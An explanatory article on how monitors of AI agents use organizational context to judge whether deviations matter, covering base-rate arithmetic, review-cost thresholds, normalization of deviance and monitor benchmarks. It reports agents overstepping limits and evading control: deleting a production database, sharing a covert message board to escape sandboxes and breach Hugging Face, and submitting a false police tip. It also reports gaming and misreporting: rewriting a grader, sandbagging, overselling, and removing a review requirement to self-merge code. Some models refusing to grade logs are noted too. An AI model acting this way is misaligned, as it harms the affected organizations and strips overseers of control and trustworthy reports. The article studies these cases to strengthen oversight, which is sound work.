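# How AI monitors should use organizational context to judge whether a deviation matters

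## What is the difference between spotting a deviation and judging that it matters?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools to take actions such as running commands, querying databases or sending messages. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps and often with nobody watching. The software around the agent keeps a transcript of each session, which contains the instructions, the agent's text and reasoning, its actions and their results.

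A company with many agents soon has more transcripts than its staff can read. Some companies therefore use a second AI system, a monitor, to read the transcripts and flag some of them. A flag (or alert) goes to a human reviewer, usually an engineer or someone on a security team. The reviewer reads the transcript, asks colleagues about anything it leaves unclear, and either closes the flag or acts on it, for instance by stopping the agent or restoring data.

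Detection means noticing a deviation, which is a departure from an instruction, a policy or usual behavior, whether or not it does harm. A significance judgment is a decision about whether the deviation calls for a response, and which one. A monitor can often detect a deviation from the transcript alone, but judging its significance frequently requires organizational context, meaning facts about the organization that are not in the transcript, such as who approved the work, which team owns a database and whether anyone kept a copy.

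### The deleted table

Suppose an agent at a software company deletes a database table of customers. The transcript contains the delete command and the database's confirmation. If the user had asked the agent to clear out test data, and the table held invented customers on a test server, the agent has done its job. But the same command could also have deleted a live table with no backup, in which case the company has lost its customer records.

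Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into mismatched credentials, and it deleted the database to fix the mismatch. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

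The company that hosted the database, Railway, published its own account. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine, with rights over the whole account, and used it to send a deletion request. Railway's programming interface honored the request exactly as it would have honored one from a deployment script. The web dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that a user could undo them, but the interface that the agent used carried them out at once. (Railway has since added the same delay there.)

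The size of the loss depended on facts that were even harder to see. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable, and Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that three months of reservations were gone. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and two days after the incident Crane confirmed that the data was back. A reviewer with the full transcript on the first day would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the loss was permanent. The incident was serious either way, but a long outage does less harm than the permanent loss of a company's records.

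*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes security as "a relational property between an action and a context", so the same action can be a violation in one context and not in another. For example, an instruction to delete one numbered file is routine cleanup in one setting and an attack in another. The paper defines context as the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the sources that have proved their identity, and the permissions that link those sources to resources.

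Siu and colleagues' framework addresses authorization, which is only part of what makes a deviation matter. An authorized user can tell an agent to delete the wrong live table, and an agent can delete a scratch file without permission and nobody will mind. A reviewer also has to know how much harm the action does. Even for authorization, the framework relies on idealized functions that identify which input led to an action and where that input came from. Siu and colleagues use these functions to specify what information a defense would need, and accept that perfect versions may never exist.

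### Four baselines for a deviation

A monitor has to compare something with a baseline to call it a deviation. Four baselines are in common use or easy to build, and they do not always give the same result.

The most obvious baseline is the instruction, but people leave things out of instructions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and looked for episodes in which the developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. They separate the instruction (what the developer explicitly asked for) from the intention (what the developer wanted). In about 38% of the episodes, the agent breached an explicit constraint, as when a developer asked for a minimal database change and the agent built a full migration procedure. In 27%, the agent misread the intention, and some episodes involved both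 problems. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever, which hardly deviates from the wording of the request.

A written policy, such as one that bans deletions in production without an approved ticket, applies to every session, whatever the user typed. Computer security has a long-standing counterpart called signature detection. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes it as deciding in advance which behavior is undesirable and then looking for it. Signature detection works quickly on known problems that are easy to write as rules, but poorly on problems nobody foresaw.

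A monitor can compare an agent's behavior with its own past behavior. Security researchers call this anomaly detection, and it treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. It can catch problems that no rule covers, but Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. With agents, this can happen without an attacker. If an agent has skipped the approval step every week since March, skipping it has become part of the baseline. An update to the underlying model can also change an agent's behavior overnight, so that the monitor flags good work as unusual.

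Comparing an agent with similar agents does not require a long history of its behavior, and it can expose a bad habit that only one agent has picked up. It fails when the whole group shares the habit, which could well happen when all the agents run on the same model. It also repeatedly flags any agent with an unusual job.

In the deleted-table example, suppose a user types "clean up the database before Friday's demo". Company policy requires a ticket for every deletion, and there is no ticket. This agent has deleted a table of the same name before each of the last six demos, while other agents at the company archive old tables instead of deleting them. The deletion arguably fits the instruction, and it fits the agent's history, but it breaks the policy and differs from what the other agents do. Counting the baselines it departs from will not show whether it matters, because none of them covers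 whether the table held real customer data. If the table was rebuilt from a script before every demo, the deletion is harmless even though it departs from two baselines. If someone connected the demo to the live database last week, the deletion is disastrous, and the agent's six earlier deletions make it look misleadingly routine.

### Unusual, mistaken and harmful

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), a network security paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, makes the classic argument against treating unusual activity as harmful. Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning, successful in so many other fields, was so little used in day-to-day intrusion detection. Part of their answer is that a system trained on normal traffic can report only that new activity differs from it. The person running the network needs to know what the activity means, for instance whether it is an attack or a new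 backup server. They call this the semantic gap. Better statistics alone will not close it, because what the activity means depends partly on local policy, and a company may forbid traffic that a university tolerates. Ordinary network traffic is also so varied that harmless oddities are common. The argument applies to AI agents with little change, since people give agents new kinds of work every week and novelty alone is weak evidence of trouble.

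*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners from seven security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. The practitioners complained about false positives, but closer questioning showed that they used the term for both false alarms, which are alerts with no real security event behind them, and benign triggers, which are correct alerts with a legitimate explanation. For example, a detector correctly reports an outdated and vulnerable version of Java, but the organization keeps it because an old system depends on it. The practitioners attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

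*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115 million alerts received over four years by the security center at a supercomputing facility in Illinois. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 49% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 were benign triggers, including the facility's own scheduled scans for weaknesses and tests by outside firms it had hired. The researchers warn that a single center with an unusually open network may not be typical. The most persistent apparent attacker in their data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the defenses and had not documented. Finding this out required asking someone, because no analysis of the network traffic could have shown it.

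Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting a database table. The flag is a detector error if the agent never deleted the table. It may have only quoted the command in a message, for example. A better detector would fix this. The flag is a benign trigger if the agent did delete the table, against general policy, but the database's owner had approved the deletion in a ticket. A detector that was better at spotting deletions would still flag this one, so the monitor needs the ticket to tell that it was approved.

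Tang and colleagues ran into both problems when they used a language model to extract episodes from their transcripts. The model flagged departures from its own standard of good behavior although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. It also attributed failures to agents based on context missing from the log, such as a project file that the conversation only mentioned. A second model pass, which checked each claim against its evidence, kept only 54% of the extracted episodes.

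Neither term covers deviations that are real, have no good excuse and still do little damage. These are the great majority in the data of Tang and colleagues, where 90.5% of the confirmed episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust for the developer. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07%, or 11 episodes out of 16,118, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The low figure is not evidence that the agents were safe when left alone, because where the log shows how a problem ended, the developer had nearly always had to object before the agent fixed it. Tang and colleagues doubt that this kind of protection will last as people delegate longer tasks. Severity was also hard to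 label, even with the whole conversation available. Two human experts agreed on it 71% of the time, and the model that did the labeling matched their settled answer in 64% of cases, its worst result on the six questions it answered.

### Why most flags do not matter

Deviations are common but serious ones are rare, so even a monitor that detects deviations perfectly can be nearly useless for deciding which ones need a response. *Wink* (2026), a paper on a system that watches coding agents and sends them corrective guidance, reports some category of misbehavior in 29% of about 42,800 production sessions over five weeks, and a failure to follow instructions in 16%. At that rate, a monitor that flagged exactly the sessions in which an agent failed to follow instructions would raise about 16,000 flags in every 100,000 sessions. If 100 of those 100,000 sessions mattered, at most 0.6% of the flags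 would point to one of them.

A more selective monitor does better, though by less than most people would guess. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 95 of the 100 sessions that matter and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900. That makes 1,998 false flags, so only about 4.5% of all its flags are for sessions that matter. This share is the monitor's positive predictive value.

Before a flag reaches the reviewer, a context check could look up the ticket, the owner and the backup, and clear the flag if the facts explain it. Suppose the check clears 90% of the false flags but also wrongly clears 5% of the true ones.

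| Stage | Sessions that matter | Sessions that do not | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After the monitor | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| After the context check | about 90 | about 200 | 31% |

The check reduces the flags the reviewer has to read from 2,093 to about 290, and nearly one in three of those is worth the time. But it also discards about five serious cases that the monitor had caught, in addition to the five that the monitor missed.

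The underlying formula is Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate (the share of all sessions that matter), t the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of the rest that it flags by mistake, then the positive predictive value is

b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f).

When b is very small, f has the largest effect on the share of flags that matter. If the monitor in the example caught all 100 serious sessions, that share would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Halving its false flags would raise the share to 8.7%.

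A quarter of a century ago, Axelsson used a medical example to explain a problem in intrusion detection. A test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick ones. Most people guess far higher, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. For a small computer installation, Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% would be. These inputs were stated assumptions, but even if they changed considerably, a low false-alarm rate could still make most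 alarms false.

Axelsson counted log records, and the choice of unit matters for agents too. A monitor that scores each action separately has many chances to make a mistake in one session. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 2% of harmless sessions that are 200 actions long.

The base rate of 100 in 100,000 is also an assumption, but a plausible one. Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, or roughly one in 1,900 sessions, which is about half the assumed rate. The true figure could well be higher, because their sessions came from developers who made their logs public and the count omits damage that nobody complained about in the conversation. The definition of "matters" affects the rate more than these gaps do. If easily reversed damage counts too, their total is 1,372 episodes, which could be as many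 as 7% of the sessions. At a base rate of 5%, the same monitor would be right in 71% of its flags with no context check, so an organization cannot judge how good its monitor is until it has decided what it means by "matters".

The context check in the example is weaker evidence than the monitor's flag. A flag multiplies the odds that a session matters by 47.5 (95% divided by 2%), while surviving the check multiplies them by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%). The check is useful because it comes second and draws on different information, such as a ticket system or a list of backups. Another AI system reading the same transcript would probably misjudge many of the same sessions, because it would see the same details that made a harmless deletion look alarming to the monitor.

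### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a 4.5% chance justifies a review depends on what the review would cost and how much loss it could prevent. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it to users of the European weather centre's forecasts. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss that bad weather would cause, it is worth taking whenever the probability of bad weather is above 10%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version for machine learning, which is to use the probabilities to calculate the expected cost of each possible decision and choose the one with the lowest.

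For a monitor, let p be the probability that a deviation matters, C the cost of a review and L the loss that the review would avert. Reviewing costs C whatever the reviewer finds. Not reviewing costs nothing if the deviation turns out to be harmless and L if it matters, which is p × L on average. Reviewing is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or

p > C / L.

If a review costs $50, the threshold is 0.1% for a potential loss of $50,000 and 10% for a potential loss of $500.

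L is the loss that the review averts, which may be much less than the harm done. If an agent has already wiped a live table that has no backup, a review the next morning cannot bring the table back, so L covers only the loss averted by stopping the agent from wiping another. The value of a review also depends on its timing, even for the same deviation. If the database holds deletions for 48 hours, as Railway's dashboard did, a review can save everything only within those two days.

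Together, the rule and the flag counts give a less reassuring result than the jump from 4.5% to 31% might suggest. The context check does help when losses are small, at $500 a case. The monitor's raw flags, at 4.5%, fall below the 10% threshold at which flags are worth reviewing, but those that remain after the check, at 31%, are above it.

At a loss of $50,000 a case, the share of raw flags that matter is already far above the 0.1% threshold. The check clears about 1,803 flags, of which just under five matter, or 0.26%, which is still above the threshold. Reviewing them all would cost about $90,000 and avert about $237,000 in losses. By the rule, the organization should not let this check close any flags when losses are this high, although it could sensibly use the check to decide which flags people read first. Reviewing the cleared flags breaks even at a loss of about $19,000 a case. All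 of this assumes that the organization has enough reviewers and that a reviewer reads the two-thousandth flag as carefully as the first, which research on alarm fatigue gives reason to doubt. If the organization can do only 300 reviews, it is better off with the check.

Organizational context can change both p and L, and a single fact may affect only one of them. Suppose the monitor in the deleted-table case starts at p = 4.5% and doesn't know what the table held. A ticket from the database's owner approving the deletion lowers p, perhaps to 0.5%, but doesn't change what the company would lose if the ticket referred to a different table. If the table was on a test server, L falls to almost nothing. A nightly backup reduces L to a day's records and the work of restoring the rest. If the owner approved the deletion and only $500 is at stake, the flag can be closed without further review. But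 if the table was live and a prompt review could still save $50,000, then even with the approval, 0.5% is five times the threshold, and someone should check that the agent deleted the table the owner meant.

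## What happens when people see a deviation and decide it can wait?

A reviewer who sees a flag may still not prevent harm, because they may lack a fact that a colleague has. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that its staff had noticed related misbehavior three times between late May and early July.

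Most of the agents in the July attack were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended them to have no open internet access and no contact with one another. But they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

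### What staff saw and what they decided

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team it was, how the team interpreted this or whom it told. Agents kept using the board through June.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which get an answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

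OpenAI has not published their reasons. The alert may have looked like a benign trigger, since a hacking test produces traffic that resembles hacking. That would account for agents attacking their assigned targets, but not for agents trading messages with agents in other sandboxes, which the test was never supposed to allow.

The agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it went down late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. A rebuilt Artifactory was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

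According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at that point that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that the rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. By the end of July 8, the agents had regained internet access and started a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

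Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. The responders had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face, but they investigated and soon began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

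### The missing facts

For each decision, somebody or some record held a fact that could have changed it.

| Decision | Missing fact | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: the activity continues | Agents were using the board to help one another reach the internet | The notes stored in Artifactory |
| June 27: the run need not stop | Similar agents had reached the internet in May | The team that saw it |
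| | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before | Artifactory's account records |
| July 5 to 7: repair the service and resume | Agents had a message board and were sharing ways around restrictions | The team from May and the June 27 responders |
| July 17: ask Hugging Face only about OpenAI's data | Agents at OpenAI had recently taken over an internal service | The July 5 responders |
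| | OpenAI's Artifactory address was part of the evidence | Hugging Face, by July 20 at the latest |

The evidence that the missing fact mattered is strongest for July 5. The leaders were already cautious enough to be willing to shut down a service that many people depended on. But they had diagnosed a security weakness that agents had exploited. Fixing the weakness, revoking the credentials and carrying on is a reasonable response to that problem, but a poor one to agents that pool what they learn, because when one of them finds another way out, the rest soon know it too. OpenAI also notes that the model behind most of the attack had been in training while the board and the internet access were available. Wiping the board could not remove whatever the model had learned from using it.

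Responders identified the message board on June 27. OpenAI does not explain why their finding did not reach the people in charge on July 5. A monitor could plausibly have helped, since matching a new incident to an earlier one on the same service requires little more than access to both records.

It is less clear that more context would have helped on June 27, when the staff knew about the board and still let the run continue. Knowing about the May sightings might have changed their minds, but so might a rule that contact between isolated agents must always be reported to someone with the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has concluded that it needs clearer rules about when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

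### A separate failure to detect

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

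That is probably a generous estimate, because it applies the system as it stood afterward to an incident whose outcome everyone knew. OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior for its review of past runs, and it does not say how much the deployed system benefits from that work. Wijk and his colleagues did not set out to confirm claims in OpenAI's report.

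Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to the days after July 8, when the agents had a new board and OpenAI's account mentions no alert until July 19. On the three earlier occasions, somebody had already noticed something. An on-call responder paged on July 9 or 10 would have faced much the same question as the one on June 27, and a day's warning would have helped a great deal only if the responder stopped the run.

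### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI's own accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post, published the same day, says "should have". Press accounts went further. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team did know, but the failure was that the company didn't know in any sense that could affect a decision.

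The more serious difficulty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar signals were not followed by a breach. Suppose that stopping an evaluation costs $20,000 in delays and that a breach like this one costs $20 million. Stopping a run is then worth the cost whenever the chance that it leads to a breach is above 0.1%. If OpenAI had 100 signals like the one on June 27 in a year and one of them preceded a breach, the chance was 1%, and letting the run continue was a mistake. If it had 10,000, the chance was 0.01%, and the on-call staff made a sensible decision that turned out badly. OpenAI's published information is consistent with either figure.

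Anthropic has released numbers of this kind for its own systems, and they show how rare serious cases can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. A closer review of those found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as severe. That is one incident per 2.3 million transcripts picked out. This rate is of little use for judging June 27, though, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, whereas OpenAI's responders had investigated an alert and confirmed that isolated agents were communicating. Confirmed cases like that are presumably much rarer than port sweeps and more likely to matter, but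 the share that matter is not public either.

The argument that the danger was only clear in hindsight defends the decision not to stop better than it defends the failure to ask other teams. If a couple of hours spent checking with them costs $200 and has a one-in-five chance of averting the $20 million loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.005%. Even the figure of one in 10,000 is higher than that. The case therefore gives fairly good grounds for thinking that the threshold for telling someone else was too high, though it cannot show where the threshold for stopping a run should have been.

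All of this depends on OpenAI's own account of who knew what. Wijk and his colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later, and their work did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's investigation process.

### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how organizations get used to warning signs. It examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a very cold morning in January 1986. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket failed, and all seven people aboard died. Engineers had found damage to the same type of seal on earlier flights, beginning in 1981, although the design assumed there would be none.

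Vaughan argued that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although a common explanation was that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule. When a flight came back with damaged seals, engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again, and the risk they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The warnings also looked weaker at the time than in hindsight, because many flights came back with no damage, and once damage became frequent it seemed routine. Vaughan also used the term structural secrecy for how specialized work and layers of reporting keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything.

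Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's account emphasizes culture when it should emphasize power. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. In Perrow's view, people with authority had heard a warning and overridden it. Vaughan covers that meeting at length and argues that the engineers' case fell short of the standard of evidence that everyone involved normally applied. The disagreement matters in practice because better information does little for an organization whose managers overrule the people who have it.

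The concept is also easy to apply after an accident. Organizations have many small deviations that never lead to anything, and people rarely write about those. Like OpenAI's report, a history of one disaster therefore doesn't count the similar cases that ended well.

Structural secrecy fits the events of July 5 closely. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the people who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, and OpenAI's leaders similarly did not know what colleagues had already found. Normalization fits less well, because it requires a group to accept a deviation and then use that acceptance as a precedent. The public record of OpenAI's case shows three sightings in about six weeks, apparently by different people, and the staff on July 5 treated what they found as a serious incident. The advice on June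 27 comes closest, because the staff confirmed a deviation and let it continue, but there is no public evidence that anyone later relied on that advice. There is also no public evidence that someone asked for a stop and was refused, as in a version of Perrow's explanation, though a company's account of its own incident might well leave that out.

An automated monitor could normalize deviance much faster than NASA did. If the monitor learns from closed flags which deviations are acceptable, a decision like the one on June 27 would make it less likely to flag the same kind of deviation again. The record of a closed flag therefore needs to include why the reviewer closed it and what the reviewer did not check.

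### When nobody has looked

In the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, by contrast, the delay came before anyone had seen the behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unintended action by Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

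On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions not to submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

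Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, which was 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay unacceptable.

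A reviewer would have needed almost no organizational context to see that this mattered. The transcript showed a real police form and an invented recollection, and no approval or ownership record at Anthropic could have made that harmless. The one important outside fact, that a spam filter had caught the tip, was in the police department's records. It affected how much harm the tip did, but not whether someone should have called the police. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

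Another of Anthropic's cases, one of the four break-ins in its September assessment, took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, during a test in which the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents in July but missed this one because the search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model did have internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August, while collecting material for outside researchers.

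## How well do today's AI monitors separate serious deviations from harmless ones?

Detection accuracy is how often a monitor correctly judges whether a deviation happened, while severity accuracy is how often it correctly judges how bad the deviation was. A monitor that spotted every deletion made without a ticket and rated them all 9 out of 10 for severity would have high detection accuracy but low severity accuracy. Most published figures for AI monitors measure detection and are easily misread as evidence that monitors can judge severity.

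### Catching agents that cheat or hold back

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT for checking monitors against human judgment. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors read 2,690 of them. They judged that 1,014 were harmless and that the other 1,676 contained behavior that could distort a test result.

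The main tests with MALT concern reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its environment in unintended ways. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. It also looked for natural sandbagging but found none, so it instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or find excuses to refuse them. A second model then deleted any mention of the instruction from the agent's reasoning, so that the agent would seem to a monitor to be acting on its own.

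In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests a year later with two of the original monitor models and three newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When monitors were set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every monitor caught, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a code library with the program grading its work and rewrote the scoring function to pass every answer. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to grade the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have gotten them to do it, but they kept METR's wording to make the results comparable.

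These catch rates are probably somewhat too high. METR found its reward hacking cases by searching for unusual scores and telltale words, with some automated classification, and then had a person check each one. Cheating that left no such trace is unlikely to be in the dataset, so nobody knows how much of it the monitors would catch. METR also warns that the sandbagging examples are often obvious, and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. Monitors were much better at detecting sandbagging when they could read the agent's reasoning, but reading it made little difference for reward hacking because the cheating was visible in the code.

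Detection was less successful in a harder test of sandbagging, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. A second team examined the models' outputs and internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

Even on MALT, a 5% false positive rate is high for a company with many agents. Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more of the real problems produced more false alarms to review. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Two flags in five would then be correct, which many security teams would be glad to have. But at a 5% false positive rate, that ratio is possible only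 if 3% to 4% of all sessions contain misbehavior. If only one session in 1,000 matters, the same monitor raises about 51 false flags for each real one.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) finds the same trade-off across a wider range of models. It tests 22 language models as monitors on examples of misbehavior paired with harmless counterparts in question answering, coding and reasoning. The models that missed less misbehavior generally raised more false alarms. Training a small model on more than 150,000 examples of known misbehavior improved it, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds.

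Hall and Thompson conclude that today's monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet good enough where a company has to catch nearly every case. An estimate of the overall rate can be corrected for the monitor's known error rates. For example, if a monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 8% of sessions, subtracting the expected false flags gives an estimate of (8 − 5) / (98 − 5), or about 3.2% of sessions with misbehavior. This estimate can be accurate even though nobody knows which flags are correct, but the correction doesn't help a reviewer decide what to do about one particular agent.

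All of these results measure how well monitors detect deviations. MALT's labels record whether an agent broke the rules of its task, and METR itself suggests that an agent that writes known answers into its code may be less concerning than one that bypasses the scoring. A monitor could detect every case of both without being able to judge which is more serious.

### Reading the Hugging Face logs with AI

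The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a much harder test, with no known correct answers to check the results against. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words) each. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI models to analyze the material, and OpenAI had to raise their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

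In their full report (METR, 2026), the investigators describe the AI agents that did much of the analysis as "often-unreliable". They thought the agents might have made errors that nobody caught, and that the agents' biases had probably influenced the investigators' own impressions. They also had no safeguard against an analysis agent that deliberately misled them. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterward that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying.

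They observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If an agent writes that a deletion is routine cleanup, or that a failing check is irrelevant, a monitor that does this will tend to agree. Its detection accuracy would suffer little, since the log shows the deletion whatever the agent wrote about it. Its severity ratings would suffer much more, because in many transcripts the agent's account is the only explanation available.

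The investigators could still establish a lot, partly because they already knew that something serious had happened and could keep asking about it. A monitor reviewing ordinary sessions does not have that advantage.

### Grading severity from a transcript

Transluce, a research organization, has tried to grade severity in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an analysis of 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce. Transluce looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a test.

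Claude Opus 5, a language model, graded each transcript using a long rubric. It recorded whether the behavior was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the behavior was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing signs of bad intent) or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use or destroying something that would be hard to restore. The researchers especially wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases. While developing the rubric, they had a second model argue against each severe verdict, then reviewed the disagreements themselves.

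Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling, compared with 0.0% and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The headline figure of about 2% for each behavior describes only the public sessions, and pooling the two sources would roughly halve it. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. That user's agents worked under unusually detailed code review rules, so they had more rules to break. The same behavior would have produced a lower rate of severe evasion on a team with no review rules.

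Recognizing the clearest severe case took little outside knowledge. Merging changes into a project's main branch required another person's approval. An agent removed that requirement, merged its own changes and then put the requirement back. The merge automatically sent the new code to a running system. The user had authorized none of this, and the agent had told the user only that it was merging.

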